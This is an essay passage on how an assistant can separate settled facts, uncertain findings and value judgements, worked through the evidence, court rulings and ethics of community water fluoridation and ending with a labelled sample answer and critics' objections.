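Rudner had expected this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 10% has still had to decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas added that scientists make such decisions throughout a study, before they state a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours in different evaluations of the same liver slides, taken from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Counting doubtful slides as cancer makes people less likely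 to miss a danger but more likely to raise a false alarm, and someone who later reads the reported probability can't undo the pathologists' choice.

In later work, Douglas argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence, so in her view scientists still can't believe whatever suits their politics.

Jeffrey's reply works well enough for most of what an assistant does. Gregor Betz defended a version of it in 2013, arguing that scientists can hedge a claim until it is practically certain, for example by giving a range instead of a single number. "The effect is probably between zero and two IQ points" is useful to cautious and bold readers alike. But the assistant still has to make a few choices, such as which harm to mention first and whether to call two points "small".

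### How much fluoridated water helps teeth

The older studies found a large benefit. *Comments on recent community water fluoridation studies* reports that a 2015 Cochrane review found children had fewer decayed, missing or filled teeth after towns introduced fluoridation, by 35% for baby teeth and 26% for permanent teeth. But most of those studies came from before the mid-1970s, when fluoride toothpaste became common. *How effective and cost-effective is water fluoridation for adults?* reports that the reviewers also thought the studies had a high risk of bias, and that the later ones no longer showed a protective effect when analysed separately.

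Cochrane's 2024 update estimated that starting fluoridation now would reduce the average number of decayed, missing or filled baby teeth by 0.24 per child (95% confidence interval from 0.52 fewer to 0.03 more). About four more children in every hundred would have no decay in their baby teeth, though that estimate was also consistent with no benefit. *Water fluoridation today*, a 2026 review that supports fluoridation, agrees that the effect has shrunk and attributes this mainly to toothpaste.

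Some towns may gain more than the average. Calgary stopped fluoridating in 2011, and seven years later about 65% of its seven-year-olds had decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55% in Edmonton, which had continued. The cities differ in other ways, but Calgary's council took the result seriously, and the city resumed fluoridation in 2025. The benefit for adults looks very small. A 2024 study of 6.4 million English dental patients aged 12 and over found about 3% fewer fillings and extractions among people with fluoridated water.

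Fluoride also leaves white marks on some children's teeth. Most are faint, but Cochrane's 2015 review estimated that at 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level the US government recommends, about 12% of people would have marks that bothered them.

### Whether it affects children's intelligence

In an August 2024 report, the US National Toxicology Program, a federal body that reviews evidence on chemicals, concluded with moderate confidence that exposure to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre of water is associated with lower IQ in children. It didn't have enough data to say whether 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level recommended for US drinking water, has any effect. The report doesn't support the claim that fluoridated water lowers IQ or the claim that the level in US water is safe, but an assistant could easily summarise it as either.

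The recommended level of 0.7 milligrams per liter is less than half of 1.5, which is reassuring but leaves a narrower margin than regulators usually want. They often divide the lowest level known to do harm by ten, to protect people who are unusually sensitive or drink a lot of water. Judge Chen divided 4 milligrams per liter by ten and got 0.4, so the recommended level looked too high. Dividing by ten is a choice about which mistake to avoid, much like the decision about the doubtful rat livers.

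Much of the evidence that fluoride causes harm comes from places with far more of it in the water than US towns add. Rob Warren, a demographer, doubted that this evidence applied to the United States and set out to check, according to Science News' *Fluoride in U.S. drinking water does not reduce IQ*. In the first of two studies, *Childhood fluoride exposure and cognition across the life course*, Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2025) followed a national sample of high school students and found no sign of harm, and the exposed students did slightly better on tests.

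The second study, *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026), used records of 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Those whose water had been fluoridated from the age of 14 had the highest average IQ, but their families' typical income was also about 50% higher than that of people never exposed. After adjusting for family background, the researchers found no meaningful difference in IQ at 16 or in thinking skills up to the age of 80. Only two of their 45 main estimates were statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance.

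The Wisconsin study provides little evidence about exposure before birth. Its participants were born around 1939, and no American town added fluoride to its water until 1945. The researchers counted some participants as exposed from birth, but only because at least one well in those participants' county had enough natural fluoride. Some of them probably drank water from other sources, and counting them as exposed would tend to hide a real effect.

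The newest worrying result concerns fluoride exposure during pregnancy. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) describes a study of 2,514 US children that used their mothers' addresses to estimate the fluoride in the mothers' water while pregnant. Above 0.675 milligrams per litre, each additional 0.5 milligrams per litre was associated with a score 3.36 points lower on tests of fluid cognition, which covers skills like solving new problems. The study found no link between fluoride and vocabulary or other learned knowledge.

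That cut-off is just below the recommended level, which made the result sound like evidence that ordinary fluoridated water is harmful. But at the rate the study found, the 0.025 milligram increase from 0.675 to 0.7 would mean a difference of about a sixth of a point. At 1.5 milligrams, the difference would be about five and a half points. According to AEGIS Dental Network's *Prenatal fluoride exposure may be linked to lower fluid reasoning*, only 17% of the children had estimated levels of 0.7 or more, so the slope is based on a few hundred of them. The researchers didn't measure fluoride from toothpaste, tea or food, and they stress that the study can't prove cause.

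Other studies of pregnancy conflict:

- University of Florida's *Study explores association between fluoride exposure in pregnancy and neurobehavioral issues* (2024) reports that among 229 American mothers and children, more fluoride in pregnancy went with more behavioural problems at age three. *Prenatal Water Fluoride Exposure and Children’s Behavioral Problems* found no such link in 5,520 American children, though it used fluoride levels in public water, a rougher measure.
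- In a Canadian group of about 500 children, one of several covered in *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water*, more fluoride in the mother's urine went with lower IQ in boys but not in girls. Researchers in Spain, whose work appears in *International fluoride symposium*, found *higher* IQ in boys and nothing clear in girls.

Fluoride is unlikely to lower intelligence in Canadian boys and raise it in Spanish boys, so chance or family background probably explains at least one of those results. HealthDay's *Fluoridated Water Doesn't Increase Risk Of Later-Life Dementia, Study Finds* (2026) describes the latest study, which found no link between lifetime exposure and thinking skills in nearly 2,500 older Irish adults, but only 5% of them had drunk fluoridated water as infants. Overall, the evidence suggests that 0.7 milligrams per litre of water has little or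 no effect on intelligence, though the evidence is weakest for exposure in the womb.

### What courts and regulators have decided

In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on May 21, 2026, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set aside Judge Chen's ruling. They held that he shouldn't have paused the case to wait for the National Toxicology Program's report when both sides had asked him to decide without it, and they told him to rule again on the evidence from the first trial. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* points out that the appeals court didn't decide whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams is dangerous. It is therefore out of date to say that a court found fluoridation harmful, and wrong to say that a court found it safe.

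The plaintiffs have asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling* in tdefender, a newsletter that campaigns against fluoridation. The Environmental Protection Agency is also reviewing fluoride's toxicity, and Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* reports that the agency published its plan for the review in August. The agency's legal limit for fluoride is still 4 milligrams per litre, nearly six times the recommended level.

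A town may not be free to decide whether to fluoridate its water. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025. Residents of Somerset, Massachusetts, voted in May of that year to stop it, but *A Massachusetts Town Voted to End Water Fluoridation* (tdefender) reports that the town needs the state legislature's permission and was still waiting for it.

### Consent and unequal dental care

People who object to fluoridation often compare it to medicine, which doctors don't normally give to adults without their consent. Towns also add chlorine to water, but chlorine makes the water safe to drink, while fluoride is meant to improve the health of the people drinking it. Residents can buy bottled water or a filter that removes fluoride, but poorer residents will find these harder to afford.

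Supporters also worry about poorer residents. A child doesn't choose whether her parents can pay for a dentist, and fluoridated water reaches her even if nobody at home reminds her to brush her teeth. She also hasn't consented to the results of a decision not to add fluoride.

Supporters of fluoridation often argue that it narrows the gap in dental health between rich and poor, but the evidence for this is weaker than many of them assume. *When “Advances” Become Substitutes for Access*, a critique of children's dentistry in England, notes that Cochrane found too little evidence to say whether it does. People can still believe that a town should put its worst-off children first, but that raises the question of whether toothbrushing at school would help them more.

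The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, considered these arguments in 2007 and concluded that local democratic procedures were the best way to decide. That is sensible, but a vote doesn't fully answer the objection about consent, because opponents of fluoridation who lose the vote still receive fluoridated water.

### An answer to "Should our town fluoridate its water?"

The sentences in the left column below make up one complete answer, suitable for an American user in late 2026.

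| Sentence | Kind |
|---|---|
| "Fluoride protects teeth, and adding it to water prevented a lot of decay before fluoride toothpaste became common." | Settled |
| "The benefit today is probably smaller: a 2024 Cochrane review estimated about a quarter of a decayed tooth fewer per child, and couldn't rule out no benefit." | Uncertain |
| "Fluoridated water also leaves white marks on some children's teeth, though most are faint." | Settled |
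| "The US National Toxicology Program has moderate confidence that fluoride above 1.5 milligrams per litre, about twice the recommended 0.7, is linked to lower IQ in children." | Uncertain |
| "Nobody knows whether 0.7 has a small effect: two large US studies of teenagers found none, but a 2026 study found lower scores on some tests in children whose mothers' water had about that much or more during pregnancy." | Uncertain |
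| "Your town could also offer supervised toothbrushing or fluoride varnish in schools, which parents can refuse." | Settled |
| "Some people think a town shouldn't use the water supply to treat residents who haven't agreed to it." | Value judgement |
| "Others think it should protect children who rarely see a dentist, even if some adults object." | Value judgement |
| "If avoiding a possible harm matters most to you, that favours the school programmes, and if you worry more about the children they would miss, that favours fluoridation." | Value judgement |
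| "Check your state's law first, because Utah and Florida ban fluoridation and some other states require it." | Settled |

A user wouldn't need to see the labels, because the wording shows which kind of claim each sentence makes. The settled sentences have no qualifiers, the uncertain ones contain "probably", "moderate confidence" or "nobody knows", and the value judgements begin with "some people think", "others think" or "if".

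The two sentences about consent and dental care are about the same length, and neither includes a rebuttal. The assistant should treat the two sides equally because no study could show that either is mistaken. Anthropic's rules also call for several perspectives on questions like this, where people have reached no moral consensus. The first sentence isn't paired with an opposing view. Some people claim that fluoride does nothing for teeth, but the assistant has no reason to mention that claim unless the user does. The sentences about uncertain findings include conflicting results because good studies conflict, and they describe what each study found so that the reader doesn't have to treat the studies as equal.

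The answer doesn't recommend anything, which may frustrate a council member who has to vote soon. If she says what she cares about most and asks which option fits, the assistant should tell her plainly. But it shouldn't volunteer the same recommendation to every council that asks about fluoridation.

### Where critics would draw the lines differently

Today's benefit is hard to call settled, because the best review doesn't rule out zero benefit. Many dentists would call it settled, and they have a reasonable case. *Water fluoridation today* states that fluoridation is still effective in children and adults, and Calgary's experience supports that for children. Others would object to the first row instead, because the early studies that found a large benefit weren't randomised and had a high risk of bias.

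Opponents of fluoridation would call the harm settled, but their objection is weaker than the dentists' because it relies on Judge Chen's reading of the studies, which predates the largest American ones. A board member of the Fluoride Action Network, one of the plaintiffs, told tdefender that Chen's finding "stands as solid as a rock" because the appeals court didn't dispute it. The court didn't endorse it either, and Chen himself disclaimed certainty.

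A follower of Douglas would question the labels. "Uncertain" can mean anything from a faint suspicion to a strong probability. Someone who thinks even a small loss of intelligence would be a disaster might also want the answer to begin with that risk rather than the benefit to teeth. Putting the benefit first is defensible because it is the reason towns fluoridate, but the evidence does not require that order.

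Some people would reject the third label. A strict libertarian considers the need for consent a moral fact rather than an opinion, and some doctors feel as strongly that a town mustn't leave poor children with rotting teeth. Either could be right, since some answers to a value judgement can be better than others. But no measurement can settle their disagreement, and if an assistant presents only one of these views, a resident may never learn that there was a choice.
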